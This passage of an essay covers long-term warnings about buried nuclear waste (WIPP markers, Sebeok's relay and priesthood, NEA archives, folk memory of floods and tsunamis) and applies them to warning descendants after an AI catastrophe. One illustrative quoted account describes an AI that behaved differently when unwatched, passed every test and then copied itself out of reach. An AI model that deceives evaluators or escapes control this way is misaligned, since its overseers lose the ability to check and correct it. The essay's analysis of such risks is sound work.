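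chance of a warning getting through = chance markers survive × chance intruders understand them

Team B agreed on one set of numbers. The table gives its estimates for people drilling for water, with survival first and understanding second.

| Technology | After 500 years | After 2,000 years | After 10,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher than today's | 0.90 × 0.90 = 0.81 | 0.85 × 0.90 = 0.77 | 0.85 × 0.99 = 0.84 |
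| Similar | 0.90 × 0.90 = 0.81 | 0.80 × 0.85 = 0.68 | 0.60 × 0.80 = 0.48 |
| Lower | 0.90 × 0.80 = 0.72 | 0.70 × 0.70 = 0.49 | 0.40 × 0.30 = 0.12 |

After 500 years, a society's level of technology makes little difference to whether it gets the warning. After 10,000 years, an advanced society has an 84 percent chance of getting it, and a less advanced one has a 12 percent chance. Archaeologists are more likely to get it than well drillers, since they would be looking for inscriptions and have more sources to consult. But even for archaeologists in a low-technology society, multiplying Team B's figures gives a chance of only 18 percent.

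Team A's members answered separately. The next table covers people with low technology drilling for water after 10,000 years.

| Expert | Markers survive | Drillers understand | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brill (architect) | 80% | 50% | 40% |
| Newmeyer (linguist) | 65% | 20% | 13% |
| Goodenough (anthropologist) | 80% | 2% | 1.6% |
| Kaplan (archaeologist) | 85% | 1% | 0.9% |
| Sullivan (astronomer) | 70% | 1% | 0.7% |
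| Ast (materials scientist) | 60% | 1% | 0.6% |
| Team B's consensus | 40% | 30% | 12% |

The two teams' estimates of the odds that the markers would last 10,000 years ranged from 40 to 85 percent across all levels of technology. The experts disagreed much more about whether anyone would understand them. Brill, who believed most strongly in a universal language of shapes, gave drillers a 50 percent chance of understanding the markers, while three of his five teammates gave them 1 percent for the same design.

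The teams even disagreed about which societies would be a greater threat to the markers. Every member of Team A thought the markers were more likely to survive 10,000 years of low technology than of high technology, partly because an advanced society could remove the whole site. Team B thought the reverse. Its members also called the probabilities the least certain part of their work and sensibly asked readers to judge the design instead. The numbers are best read as a sign of how little the experts knew, although nearly all of them expected the warning to work least well on people who had lost modern technology.

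Such people might not reach the waste. Anyone looking for water near WIPP would find it far above the repository, too salty to drink, and would have little reason to continue through hundreds of meters of salt. Depth alone would not stop them, since Chinese drillers using bamboo, muscle and a heavy iron bit had sunk a well more than 1,000 meters deep by 1835. The danger would be greater later, once a recovering society had rebuilt its drilling industry and wanted oil. If its scholars had not yet relearned the old languages, Team B's figures for a society like today's would be too optimistic.

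### Understanding a warning and obeying it

Sandia had also asked for a third probability, the chance that people who understood the message would act on it, but both teams declined to give one. The EPA's rule is about accidental intrusion, so Team A reasoned that its job ended once people understood the warning, since anyone who drilled after that would be doing it on purpose. Trauth and colleagues state the underlying assumption that people who know what is buried and why it is dangerous will leave it alone.

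This is a reasonable reading of the rule, but it leaves out whether people who understand a warning will heed it. Team B acknowledged that it could not guarantee any message would stop people. Its members pointed out that smokers ignore the health warnings on tobacco, and that high-voltage signs on Washington's subway tracks can attract reckless or suicidal people. They expected drillers to be more careful, because a deep well takes planning, which gives people time to consider a warning. Even so, if one in five crews that understood the message drilled anyway, the 84 percent in Team B's most favorable case would fall to 67 percent.

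### The case for leaving the site unmarked

Two of the four teams on the earlier panel advised against marking the site at all, because markers would attract curious people. In *Science* in 1977, Gene Rochlin had also suggested leaving waste sites unmarked. Ancient builders put threatening guardian figures in tombs, but robbers broke in anyway because they knew the contents were valuable. A colossal monument in an empty desert could likewise suggest that something precious was underneath.

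Both marker teams rejected this advice. Team B thought an unmarked site would be extremely risky because companies were already extracting oil, gas and potash nearby. Team A argued that people have a right to know about a danger under their feet, and that failing to warn them would abdicate moral responsibility. It added that so much buried metal and radioactive material, and a slight sinking of the ground, would mark the site anyway, so the builders might as well explain it. This argument works only for people with good instruments, who are also the most likely to understand the inscriptions. A less advanced society would probably notice nothing. In any case, Sandia had told the panel that it would have to design markers even if it recommended against them, because the rule required them.

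The case against marking WIPP is weaker because the waste is buried so deep. A treasure hunter with a shovel could dig for years without getting near it, so most of the people a monument attracted would be in no danger. The case would be much stronger for something dangerous in a shallow vault. It still has some merit at WIPP because markers could help people who want the waste itself. Team A planned to include a world map of other repositories, with diagrams accurate to about 4 kilometers, so that people could check whether the warnings elsewhere were still in place. Someone looking for plutonium could use the same map to find it.

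Woodruff Sullivan, the astronomer on Team A, questioned whether the markers were worth the cost. He thought the most effective warning would be a limited amount of sickness or death among the first people to break in, which would keep others away. He wanted somebody to estimate the likely deaths over 10,000 years and weigh them against the expense. The harm might well be small. In one set of calculations, people who ate beef from cattle watered near the site after an accidental drilling received radiation doses well within international guidelines. But the illness would deter others only if they connected it to the hole. Team A warned in its own inscription that the sickness may take many years to appear, and a society without modern medicine might never make the connection.

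### What the government plans to build

The EPA allowed the Department of Energy to argue that markers would reduce accidental drilling, but not that they would eliminate it. In its 1996 application to open WIPP, the department assumed that markers and records would prevent 99 percent of such drilling for several centuries after the guards left. The EPA rejected that figure when it approved the site in 1998. Sandia said in 2015 that the safety calculations included no benefit from markers. The repository must therefore meet its release limits even if nobody notices a warning, and the markers are an additional precaution.

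The department's marker plan, published in 2004, is closer to Team B's design than to Team A's. A plain rectangular bank of earth about 10 meters high would surround the area above the waste, with magnets and radar reflectors inside it so that instruments could detect it. Sixteen granite pillars would stand just inside the bank, and another 32 would mark the edge of the government's land, about 6 kilometers on a side. An information center would stand in the middle. Two buried rooms would hold further copies of the detailed messages, and small warning disks would lie in the soil. The plan uses Team A's seven languages for the inscriptions but omits the giant lightning bolts.

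The permanent markers will not go up until WIPP closes, which some official estimates put in the 2080s. Both of Sandia's teams had asked for tests of the messages and the stone in the meantime. Team A's members thought testing the messages was especially important because they were all white and highly educated, and only one was a woman. Before anyone carved the warnings in granite, they wanted to try them on people from many countries and backgrounds, including some from societies with little modern technology.

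## How long societies remember a danger

WIPP's planners designed markers to work even if nobody maintained them for thousands of years. The alternative is a chain of people who renew the warning before it becomes unreadable, so that no single message has to last more than a few generations. *Pandora's Box* (Sebeok 1982) describes such a chain, which Sebeok had devised for the Human Interference Task Force. The fuller version came out in 1984.

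### A relay of messages

Sebeok started from the fact that old forms of a language become hard to read. English speakers struggle with Middle English and cannot read Old English without training. He expected many drawings and symbols to become just as obscure, because their meaning also depends on custom. He therefore wanted the messages at a burial site to address only the next three generations, in ordinary English with simple pictures. A second message would ask people to rewrite the first in about 250 years, in whatever form then worked best, and to pass on the same request. Archivists would also rewrite the technical records, correcting the science as they went. Although 250 years is longer than three generations, most English speakers can still read texts from the 1770s.

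Over 10,000 years, people would have to renew the messages about 40 times. If each renewal has the same independent chance s of succeeding, the chance that n renewals in a row all succeed is

sⁿ

| Chance that each renewal succeeds | Chance the chain lasts 1,000 years (4 renewals) | Chance it lasts 10,000 years (40 renewals) |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 66% | 1.5% |
| 95% | 81% | 13% |
| 99% | 96% | 67% |
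| 99.9% | 99.6% | 96% |

A relay is therefore a promising way to send a message 1,000 years ahead, but it is doubtful over 10,000 years. Using several chains would improve the odds. If five chains each had a 95 percent chance of surviving each renewal, the chance that at least one lasted 10,000 years would be about 50 percent. This assumes that the chains fail for unrelated reasons, and a worldwide collapse could break all five at once.

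A society can sometimes revive a tradition after a long interruption. Since 690, the priests of the Ise shrine in Japan have rebuilt it in the same form roughly every twenty years. Civil wars stopped the work for more than 120 years in the fifteenth and sixteenth centuries, but the priesthood survived and eventually resumed it.

Societies can preserve a symbol more easily than they can remember what it means. About 3,000 years ago, people cut a horse into a chalk hillside at Uffington in southern England. Grass would cover it within decades if nobody cleaned it, so around a hundred generations must have maintained it, but nobody now knows what its makers meant by it.

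### The atomic priesthood

Sebeok saw that later generations might ignore a request from the past, so he proposed enforcing it through an "atomic priesthood", a committee that would choose its own members and stay independent of governments. It would include physicists, linguists, anthropologists and experts on radiation sickness. Only the committee would know the truth about the site, while everyone else would learn a "false trail", an invented legend retold in a yearly ritual, and would avoid the place out of superstition. The committee might also hint at supernatural punishment for anyone who failed to renew the messages.

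He acknowledged that the folklorists he consulted knew of no precedent for planting a legend like this. The nearest parallel they could think of was the curses on Egyptian royal tombs, which had not stopped robbers.

Secrecy makes the plan fragile, because the priests could die out and take their knowledge with them, as the Torres Islands' canoe makers did. It also gives the priests power. Fabbri and Bastide (1984), in *Living detectors and complementary signs*, warned that if only the priests knew where the waste lay, they might use it to terrorize everyone else whenever somebody questioned their authority. They also doubted that anyone could found a religion to carry the message, since so many old religions have disappeared.

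The legend could also change over time. People who believed in a curse would have no way to tell which details mattered, and might keep the ritual but forget where the danger was. The priests themselves might come to believe the legend and forget the physics behind it. The curse would also be a false threat, which WIPP's marker teams later rejected as too easy to disprove.

### Color-changing cats

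Fabbri and Bastide were answering a German journal of semiotics, the study of signs, which had asked scholars how to tell people 10,000 years from now about nuclear waste. Mraz (2018), in *Knowledge Preservation for Nuclear Waste Repositories*, lists some of the other replies, including an artificial moon to store data and a mathematical code written into living matter. Nobody has developed any of them for use.

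Fabbri and Bastide wanted people to remember that waste sites exist and how to detect radiation, but to forget where the sites are, so that nobody could exploit the waste or treat a forbidden place as a dare. They thought songs and stories could never preserve instructions for building a radiation detector, whereas an animal would reproduce even if nobody understood it. They therefore suggested breeding an animal whose skin would change color near radiation, perhaps a cat, because people have kept cats in their homes since ancient Egypt. A name such as "ray cat", along with proverbs and folk tales, would remind people of its purpose.

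The biology is doubtful. Their example of a suitable trait was xeroderma pigmentosum, an inherited disease that leaves spots on the skin, but its main trigger is ultraviolet light, so sunlight could cause a false alarm. The trait would not benefit the cat, so it would probably fade over many generations unless breeders selected for it, which they would do only if they remembered why it mattered. A cat on the surface would also not react to waste hundreds of meters below, so it could warn people to leave after a leak but could not stop them from drilling. If people had forgotten the site's location, they would also find it harder to locate and repair the leak.

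The idea has nevertheless spread well since 2014, when an American radio program revived it after it had been nearly forgotten. Fans then produced a song, T-shirts and a documentary. People passed it on because they enjoyed it, which is rarely true of official warnings, but a few years of popularity are poor evidence that it would last for centuries.

### The Nuclear Energy Agency's approach

The most systematic work comes from the Nuclear Energy Agency (NEA), an intergovernmental body whose members include most countries with nuclear power. From 2011 to 2018 it brought together waste agencies, regulators and archivists from 14 countries. The group's final report, *Preservation of Records, Knowledge and Memory (RK&M) Across Generations* (2019), drops the priesthood but keeps Sebeok's relay and his insistence on saying the same thing in many ways.

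The NEA report defines a record as information on some medium, knowledge as the ability to understand and use it, and memory as the awareness that it exists and why. An archive of readable files is useless if nobody thinks to look there. NEA recommends combining *mediated* transmission, in which each generation passes information to the next, with *non-mediated* transmission, in which an object such as a marker carries it directly to readers in the distant future. The report describes 35 mechanisms in nine groups and advises each country to choose several that refer to one another and would not all fail together.

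NEA also changed the purpose of the message, which earlier American designers mostly meant to frighten people away. NEA wants to inform people so that they can decide for themselves what to do with the site, including whether to open it. A society that knew how to handle the waste might have good reasons to do so.

NEA's *Developing a Key Information File for a Radioactive Waste Repository* (2019) describes a short document for readers without specialized knowledge, which would follow the same format in every country. The file covers why the repository exists, where it is, how engineers built it, what it contains, why they consider it safe, and where to find fuller records. It ends with a list of similar repositories elsewhere, so one surviving copy could lead readers to other sites. NEA wants the file distributed widely and openly in several languages, the reverse of what Fabbri and Bastide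 recommended. That makes the information much harder to lose but also available to anyone who wants the waste.

The agency's Expert Group on Awareness Preservation took over the subject. NEA's *Remembering the Past in the Future* (2025) reports on the group's November 2022 workshop in Dessel, Belgium, with about 85 experts from 16 countries. They met in a visitor center that Belgium's waste agency had developed with local residents near a planned disposal site. Unlike a warning monument, the center gives people an ordinary reason to keep coming back. A combined group now handles both archives and awareness. Holtorf (2026), in *Futures Workshop on Nuclear Waste*, describes a day in June 2026 when about 20 of its members used the Key Information File to practice thinking about how different future readers might be.

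Practice lags behind these plans. Mraz quotes a 2017 European Commission review that found little about preserving knowledge in most member states' waste programs. France is an exception. Its waste agency, Andra, keeps records on long-lasting paper at two sites, updates them every five years, and works with committees of local residents. Yet it is partly uncertain what one of its sites contains because of how operators once ran it. That site took waste from 1969 to 1994. JAIF, a Japanese nuclear industry association, reports that poor records and lost knowledge also led to massive cleanup costs at Maxey Flats, an American site. In both cases, as with Fogbank, knowledge was lost within a few decades.

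### What would survive a collapse

*Between Memory and Forgetting* (Felt, Demeter and Pottin, 2025) points out that preserving knowledge of nuclear waste depends on centuries of social stability, which a collapse would end. The table gives a rough judgment of what would happen to each of NEA's nine groups if society fell back to pre-industrial farming.

| Group | Example | After a collapse |
|---|---|---|
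| Regulation | National waste laws | Stops with the government |
| Oversight | Monitoring, land-use controls | Stops when staff leave |
| International mechanisms | Treaties, shared catalogs | Stop with the organizations |
| Knowledge management | Training successors | Stops when staff leave |
| Memory institutions | Archives, libraries, museums | Paper may last, but people may lose track of it |
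| Record sets and summaries | Key Information File | Some copies may last |
| Culture, education and art | Schools, local traditions | Schools may close, but stories can continue |
| Time capsules | Sealed box of records | May last, but someone must find it |
| Markers | Inscribed stones | May last, perhaps unread |

Four of the nine would fail almost immediately. The Key Information File has a better chance than a national archive because it is short and common, but people would still have to recopy it before they lost the language. Only stories told at home could keep being renewed without any organization. Historians can partly answer whether those stories would keep people safe, since communities have had many chances to remember floods, tsunamis and epidemics.

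### Seven floods in Bohemia

Fanta, Šálek and Sklenicka (2019), in *How long do floods throughout the millennium remain in the collective memory?*, examined where people founded towns and villages in what is now the Czech Republic. They chose seven extreme floods between 1118 and 1845 on the Vltava, the river that runs through Prague. They compared the heights above the nearest watercourse of 1,293 settlements founded in the 25 years before each flood or the 50 years after it.

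Fanta and colleagues studied seven floods and found that people built higher up in the first 25 years after a flood. In the next 25, they went back to building about as low as before, and a larger sample showed no further change in the third and fourth generations. The shortest gap between two of the floods was 61 years, so these results suggest that people had always gone back to building low before the next flood came. The researchers conclude that flood memory depends on living witnesses, and they call the idea that communities hand down such knowledge over long periods a myth.

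That conclusion goes further than the data, which show where people built, not what they knew. A founder might have remembered the flood and still built near water, because a village needs water every day and the next flood might not come for a century. The same pattern appeared in the rest of the country, which the researchers had meant to use as a control, though they reply that many of the floods hit other rivers too. When they looked directly at flood zones, with only 252 settlements, they found no overall difference between the periods before and after the floods. In the Vltava region, settlements founded just after a flood stood higher in later centuries than in earlier ones, which could mean that people were slowly learning, or only that they were moving into hillier country.

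The result is discouraging even on the more generous reading, in which people remember the danger but still build houses by the river because convenience matters more to them.

### Tsunami stones and the *smong*

Hundreds of stones along Japan's coasts commemorate tsunamis, and some have inscriptions telling people where not to build. The best known is at Aneyoshi, a hamlet in the northeast. A tsunami in 1896 left two survivors there, and another in 1933 left four. Residents then moved uphill and put up the stone, which forbids building houses below it. In 2011 a tsunami rose about 40 meters up the valley and stopped roughly 100 meters short of the stone. Every house survived, but a mother and her three children from the hamlet died while away from home.

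Aneyoshi is famous because people there heeded the stone's warning. Along the same coast, several villages moved uphill after the 1896 tsunami, but many families moved back within about a decade because fishermen wanted to live near their boats. The 1933 tsunami killed about 3,000 people. After the Second World War, people built up the low ground below many of the stones, partly because new seawalls made it look safe. The 2011 tsunami killed more than 18,000 people.

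Nearly all of the almost 3,000 elementary and junior high school pupils in the city of Kamaishi survived the 2011 tsunami. Local people had an old saying, *tendenko*, which means that in a tsunami everyone should run for high ground separately without waiting for relatives. Schools had spent several years reviving this memory through drills.

Families on the Indonesian island of Simeulue passed down the memory of a 1907 tsunami, which killed a large part of the population, with little help from institutions. Survivors called it *smong*, and grandparents told children to run to the hills if the ground shook hard and the sea drew back. On December 26, 2004, an enormous earthquake struck close to the island. The geologist Brian McAdoo and colleagues interviewed survivors and found that waves reached the northern village of Langi about eight minutes after the shaking, by which time everyone there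 had fled. Seven of Simeulue's roughly 78,000 people died, while more than 160,000 died or went missing in the rest of Aceh province, on the Sumatran mainland.

Some of that difference comes from geography, since most villages on Simeulue have hills close behind them while much of the mainland coast is flat. A 2007 tsunami in the Solomon Islands allows a fairer comparison, between groups living on the same coasts. Islanders with a tradition about such waves ran inland, while settlers whose families had come from Kiribati, which had no such tradition, died in disproportionate numbers. Both cases suggest that a story can save lives about a century after the last disaster. Caution in Bohemia lasted roughly half as long, even on a generous count.

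### Seven thousand years of sea-level stories

The geographer Patrick Nunn and the linguist Nicholas Reid have argued that societies can remember for far longer. In a 2016 paper they collected Aboriginal stories from 21 places around Australia about a time when the coast lay farther out. In one, the ancestral figure Ngurunderi chases his wives as they walk across to what is now Kangaroo Island, and makes the sea rise and drown them.

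For each story, Nunn and Reid estimated how much lower the sea must have been for the land it describes to be dry, then looked up when the sea was last that low. The walk to Kangaroo Island was last possible about 10,000 years ago. Because the sea reached roughly its present height about 7,000 years ago, they concluded that all the stories are at least that old. They suggest that Aboriginal kinship rules kept the stories accurate by making particular relatives responsible for checking how a person told them.

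Seven thousand years is about 280 generations. If a story passed down a single line of tellers, each generation would need a 99.75 percent chance of passing it on correctly for the story to have an even chance of surviving intact. Such reliability is more plausible in a community, where many tellers can correct one another.

The weak point is the dating, which shows when the land flooded, not when people first told the story. People who saw a shallow strait with an island beyond it could have worked out, or imagined, that their ancestors had once walked across. Europeans wrote most of the stories down after colonization, by which time some Aboriginal people had heard about Noah's flood from missionaries. Stories about Port Phillip Bay, next to Melbourne, may describe a more recent flood. Geologists have found evidence that much of the bay dried out when sand blocked its entrance, and that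 the sea returned only about 1,000 years ago. Nunn and Reid reply that so many separate communities are unlikely to have invented the same kind of story. Their case is plausible for some of the 21 places, but the evidence that a memory lasted 7,000 years is weaker than the evidence that memory of the 1907 tsunami lasted a century.

Even if the dates are right, the stories preserve the memory of an event rather than a precaution, because the sea had stopped rising and nobody had to do anything about it.

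### The influenza of 1918

The 1918 influenza killed perhaps 50 million people, and the historian Alfred Crosby later called it America's forgotten pandemic. People disagree about whether memory of it helped when Covid-19 arrived a century later.

Those who think society remembered the 1918 influenza pandemic can point to specialists. In 2007 the historian Howard Markel and colleagues compared 43 American cities and found that those that closed schools and banned gatherings earlier and for longer had fewer deaths in 1918 and 1919. US health officials used this finding in their pandemic plans, and the advice to "flatten the curve" in 2020 came partly from that work. The economist Robert Barro, however, found that the 1918 measures lowered the peak in deaths without clearly reducing the total, perhaps because cities lifted them too soon.

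Remembering influenza may also have misled people. Britain's official Covid-19 inquiry concluded in 2024 that the government had prepared for the wrong pandemic, because it had planned for flu and given little thought to stopping the spread of a different virus. Taiwan had learned from SARS, which is more closely related to Covid-19 than flu is. Many of its officials had fought SARS in 2003, and Taiwan began inspecting passengers from Wuhan on the last day of 2019. New Zealand also did well, though it had almost no experience of SARS.

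Samoa is the best candidate for a society that acted on popular memory of the 1918 influenza. The disease killed about a fifth of the people in what was then Western Samoa after officials let an infected ship dock, while neighboring American Samoa kept ships out and had no deaths. Samoa closed its borders early in 2020. But a measles epidemic had killed 83 people there months before, and memory of that epidemic could explain the decision equally well.

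The memory of the 1918 flu probably helped some governments, but mostly because historians and epidemiologists had studied old records and officials were willing to listen. After a collapse, few places would have any of these people.

### What the lasting memories have in common

The successful warnings are tied to a place or an event that people cannot miss. Residents of Aneyoshi pass the stone on the road to the sea. On Simeulue, the earthquake is the signal, and smaller tremors prompt grandparents to retell the story. Low water in the Elbe exposes "hunger stones" with inscriptions from earlier droughts, including an instruction at Děčín to weep if the stone is visible. People founding settlements in Bohemia had no such reminder of floods when they chose a site on a dry day.

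They also call for a simple action. People can obey "run uphill" without a theory of tsunamis or a judgment about probabilities, even if they believe that a spirit moves the sea. A rule like this can survive even when the explanation attached to it changes a good deal.

The burden of a precaution matters at least as much. Running from a false alarm wastes an hour, whereas living away from the river or the boats is inconvenient every day. People in Bohemia and on much of the Japanese coast abandoned this kind of precaution. Aneyoshi kept to it for 78 years, but it was a tiny community that had nearly died out twice.

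If reindustrialization took one to five centuries, the people who completed it would live four to twenty generations after the collapse. By 2004, the story of the *smong* had lasted about a century, the low end of that range. There is little evidence that a popular memory can still change what people do after longer than that, especially when they have something to gain by ignoring it.

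## What a warning about AI would say and whether it would be heeded

By the time survivors' descendants could build advanced AI again, popular memory of the catastrophe would probably be too faint to protect them, so a warning would have to rely mostly on records. The obvious model is the programs to warn future generations about buried nuclear waste, but waste is much easier to warn about. It stays in one place, so a marker can stand over it, and a crew that drills into it mainly harms itself and its neighbors for little gain. People could rebuild AI wherever they had enough chips and electricity, and they would expect to profit or win wars with it while everyone else shared the danger.

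A waste warning also does some good each time somebody obeys it, but a single group that ignored an AI warning could undo everyone else's restraint. If ten groups could build dangerous AI and each independently had a 90 percent chance of heeding the warning, the chance that all ten would heed it would be 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 percent.

Old computers are the closest AI equivalent of a waste site. An essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Warning Aliens About the Dangerous AI We Might Create*, proposes radioing other civilizations to tell them not to run or build anything based on a message from Earth until they have checked that no malicious AI controls the planet. Descendants who found a working drive in a ruined data center would need similar advice. Obeying it could mean giving up an old AI model that might be worth a fortune to them, but at least the warning could be attached to the machine.

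An AI warning has an advantage because only people who can build computers need to understand it. Their society would have linguists, libraries and scanners. WIPP's marker designers judged advanced societies far more likely to understand an old message than societies with little technology. The warning would also probably be read after centuries rather than ten thousand years, so scholars would find its language easier to decipher. It could therefore be much longer than anything a well driller would read.

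### Earlier proposals for messages to a later civilization

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, considered a much harder version of the problem, in which humans die out and another intelligent species evolves hundreds of millions of years later. *Sending a message to the future* (Christiano, 2018) suggests leaving that species some carefully chosen advice. In a later interview, *Paul Christiano on whether we should leave a helpful message* (Wiblin and Harris, 2019), he said he would tell the readers about technologies that seem good on balance and leave out the dangerous ones. He would also tell them that AI alignment had turned out to be a problem, since they might not be thinking about it yet.

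Christiano thought nonhuman readers could decode such a message if it were long enough. It might include 10,000 concepts, each with a hundred pictures, a hundred sentences and a hundred attempted definitions. He thought any civilization that found a message from a more advanced one would make decoding it a top priority. He first budgeted about $10 million but told Wiblin and Harris that $100 million was more realistic, mostly for a landmark that readers could still find after so long. A message to human descendants would need neither that landmark nor the million pictures, so it should cost far less.

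In *Surviving Global Risks Through the Preservation of Humanity's Data on the Moon*, Turchin and Denkenberger (2018) also write for a species that might appear in about 100 million years. They want information about global risks to come first, so that readers can use it immediately. But people may not know which risk will destroy them until days before it does, so they propose a device on the Moon that would record about 100 kilobytes of news from Earth (roughly 17,000 words) to a disk every day and seal the disk in a deep hole if the transmissions stopped. The record would be enough to reconstruct most disasters, but it would be less reliable for an AI takeover attempt, because an AI that controlled the networks could falsify the news or keep transmitting after everyone had died.

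A lunar archive could also serve people already living on the Moon. Ezell, Lazarian and Loeb (2022), in *A Lunar Backup Record of Humanity*, compare their archive to an aircraft's black box. They expect people who inherited a detailed chronology of the disaster to care more about catastrophic risks than people do now. They offer no evidence for this, and the history of building on flood plains suggests this greater concern would not follow automatically.

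Other projects aim mainly to pass on useful knowledge. A founder of the Arch Mission Foundation, which wants to put a large library on the Moon, described it to Scientific American as an insurance policy for humanity's data. Centauri Dreams' *The Apkallu Initiative* (2018) proposes a durable object to help people who have fallen back to hunting and gathering restart civilization. If such projects succeeded without including a warning, they would help people reach the dangerous stage sooner.

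### What a warning gives away

A warning about AI is also an *information hazard*, true information whose spread can cause harm. Anyone who learns that AI nearly destroyed the world also learns that AI is possible and extremely powerful. In a 1999 memo, Ayman al-Zawahiri, who later led al-Qaeda, wrote that his side had noticed biological weapons only because its enemies kept saying how easy they were to make.

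Warnings about AI may already have sped up its development. Eliezer Yudkowsky has argued since the early 2000s that superintelligence could kill everyone. In 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else to speed up advanced AI, by getting many people interested in it and helping DeepMind find funding. Altman may have been teasing a critic, but DeepMind's founders did meet an early investor through a conference that Yudkowsky's institute organized.

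Engineers who know that a method works can also focus their research on it. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, and kept most details of the training secret. By January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek had published a model of similar ability and an account of how to train one. Descendants would need far longer than DeepSeek did because they would also have to make the chips, but they could skip decades of research into approaches that failed.

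The main reason not to worry too much that a warning would reveal AI to descendants is that they would probably learn about it from ruins and records anyway, as Matt Putz argued in a comment on MacAskill's model. If so, staying silent would deprive them of the warning without hiding the technology.

The trade-off can be written as a simple condition. Let u be the chance that descendants would learn about advanced AI anyway, and h the number of percentage points by which learning of it from the warning would raise their risk if they would not otherwise have known. Let b be the average number of points by which the advice in the warning would lower the risk. Sending the warning is worthwhile if

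b > (1 − u) × h

If h is 20 points, the advice has to lower the risk by more than two points when u is 90 percent, and by more than a fifth of a point when u is 99 percent. If u is only 50 percent, which might be realistic after a return to foraging, the threshold is ten points. Even then, people who had rebuilt computers would be excavating old cities with good instruments, and the first civilization thought of AI without anyone's help, so leaving no warning might delay AI's return but would be unlikely to prevent it.

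Technical details need a separate calculation. People would learn from ruins and encyclopedias that AI had existed and roughly how it worked, but perhaps not how to train a large model without wasting months of computing. For these details, u is lower and h may be higher, so the case for publishing them is weaker.

### A layered AI warning

One solution is to divide the message into layers, as WIPP's designers did, and decide separately how widely to spread each one. The shortest layer could be a single sentence:

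> Before you build a machine that can do the work of the people who build it, read what happened to us.

This would be true after almost any AI catastrophe, whereas "thinking machines killed us" would be false if terrorists had used an obedient AI to design a pathogen. Like the hazard memories that lasted, it also links a simple action to something people can notice. But the link is much weaker than the one between an earthquake and a tsunami. AI might take over its builders' work one task at a time, and companies would have good reasons to insist that it hadn't yet taken over.

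The next layer would be an account of perhaps twenty pages. If misaligned agents had caused the collapse, part of it might read:

> The companies tested each system before releasing it. The last system passed every test. Two engineers reported that it behaved differently when it thought nobody was watching. Their managers believed them but were afraid of losing to a rival, so they gave the system control of their other machines. Eleven weeks later it began copying itself to places they could not reach.

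An account like this gives later officials something to check. They could ask whether their own tests had the same flaw and whether anyone was ignoring an engineer. It reveals almost nothing about how to build the system. The technical layers would reveal more:

| Layer | Reader | Carrier | Benefit | What it gives away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One sentence | Anyone who can read | Stone, coins, schoolbooks | Leads people to the full account | That such machines are possible |
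| Short account | Officials, journalists, students | Acid-free paper in many libraries | Shows which early signs people missed and why | That AI was valuable enough to race for |
| Failed approaches | Engineers and regulators | Microfilm or etched metal | Stops people from trusting a test that failed before | Some facts about how developers trained AI |
| Safety methods in full | Specialists close to building advanced AI | Film printed with digital code | Saves years of research | Training methods that can also make AI more capable |

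The carriers in the table also determine when people could read each layer. People can read paper without equipment, but they need a scanner and a computer to read digital code on film. In our own history, engineers first scanned a photograph into a computer in 1957, about 65 years before GPT-4. A similar gap would give descendants decades to study the safety methods before they needed them.

A cryptographer could try to control the date more exactly by locking the text behind a long calculation. In 1999 the computer scientist Ron Rivest published a puzzle he expected to take 35 years to solve. Bernard Fabrot, a programmer, solved it in 2019 after running an ordinary computer for about three and a half years. Such a lock is hard to time, and it would open first for whoever had the most computing power, who might keep the contents secret.

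### An archive of alignment research

The archive of alignment research that MacAskill recommends could be on paper, microfilm or etched metal. One reader suggested printing and storing AI safety papers but called it probably a dumb idea, and MacAskill disagreed that it was dumb. Another reader had already compiled a downloadable collection but had not updated it for a couple of years.

An archive would be cheap to make. A thousand papers of 30 pages each come to 30,000 pages, which would fit on three disks like the Long Now Foundation's Rosetta Disk. Printing a hundred sets on paper at five cents a page would cost $150,000, plus binding and storage. Choosing the papers and writing an introduction for people who had never seen a neural network would probably cost more than printing them.

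One of MacAskill's commenters doubted that an archive would make much difference. The commenter expected a society set back a hundred years to recover in less than a century, while specialist hard drives still worked and books were everywhere. This objection is good for a shallow collapse but much weaker if reindustrialization took several centuries, because the drives would have failed and few safety papers were ever printed.

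A more serious problem is that published research leaves out much of what descendants would need. Researchers seldom write papers about methods that failed, and MacAskill notes that a small number of people hold most of the knowledge of what failed and why. After an AI catastrophe, that knowledge would be the most useful part of the research. Funders could start paying researchers now to write down their failures in plain language, which might also help prevent the catastrophe.

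### Why people who understood might still build it

WIPP's designers could assume that people who understood the danger would mostly leave the waste alone. That assumption is much less safe for AI. In a hypothetical case, two countries can each build advanced AI or hold back. If both hold back, each gets 50 points. If either builds and the AI escapes control, both get nothing. If the AI stays under control, a country that builds alone gets 100 and the other gets 10. If both build and the AI stays under control, each has an even chance of winning, so each gets 55 on average.

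The table shows the average result for one country under two sets of beliefs. Doubtful leaders think the AI has a 10 percent chance of escaping if one country builds it and a 30 percent chance if both race to build it. Alarmed leaders put those chances at 60 and 80 percent.

| Beliefs and choice | If the other country holds back | If the other country builds |
|---|---|---|
| Doubtful, hold back | 50 | 9 |
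| Doubtful, build | 90 | 38.5 |
| Alarmed, hold back | 50 | 4 |
| Alarmed, build | 40 | 11 |

Leaders who doubt the warning do better by building, whether or not the other country does. Both countries therefore build and average 38.5 points, although each could have had 50 if both had held back. Leaders alarmed by a warning would prefer to hold back if the other country did too, but would still build if they expected the other to. A convincing warning can therefore make an agreement possible, but each side also needs a way to check that the other is keeping it.

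How bad leaders consider the catastrophe also matters. If they count it as a loss of C points instead of zero, building alone is worse than mutual restraint once the chance of losing control exceeds

50 / (100 + C)

That is 50 percent if C is zero and 5 percent if C is 900. Descriptions of what the survivors lived through might therefore discourage building as much as a better estimate of the odds would.

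### Guns in Tokugawa Japan

Writers who think societies can give up powerful technologies often cite Japan. Portuguese traders brought guns there in 1543, and within a few decades Japanese armies were using thousands of them. In *Giving Up the Gun* (1979), Noel Perrin argued that Japan then largely went back to swords. The Tokugawa shoguns, who ruled from 1603, restricted gunmaking to licensed workshops and ordered fewer and fewer guns, partly because samurai disliked a weapon that let a peasant kill a trained swordsman.

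Historians have since challenged much of this. Conrad Totman argued that Japan needed fewer guns because the shoguns had ended its civil wars. Japan stopped improving its guns but kept many of them. Lords stored them in armories, and David Howell has shown that farmers owned large numbers to protect crops from boar and deer.

Tokugawa Japan could limit guns because one government dominated the country and no foreign army threatened it. When Western warships appeared in the nineteenth century, domains such as Saga raced to cast modern cannon. A single power that controlled the world's chip factories might similarly hold back AI for a long time, but its restraint could end as soon as it had a serious rival.

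### Biological weapons and human cloning

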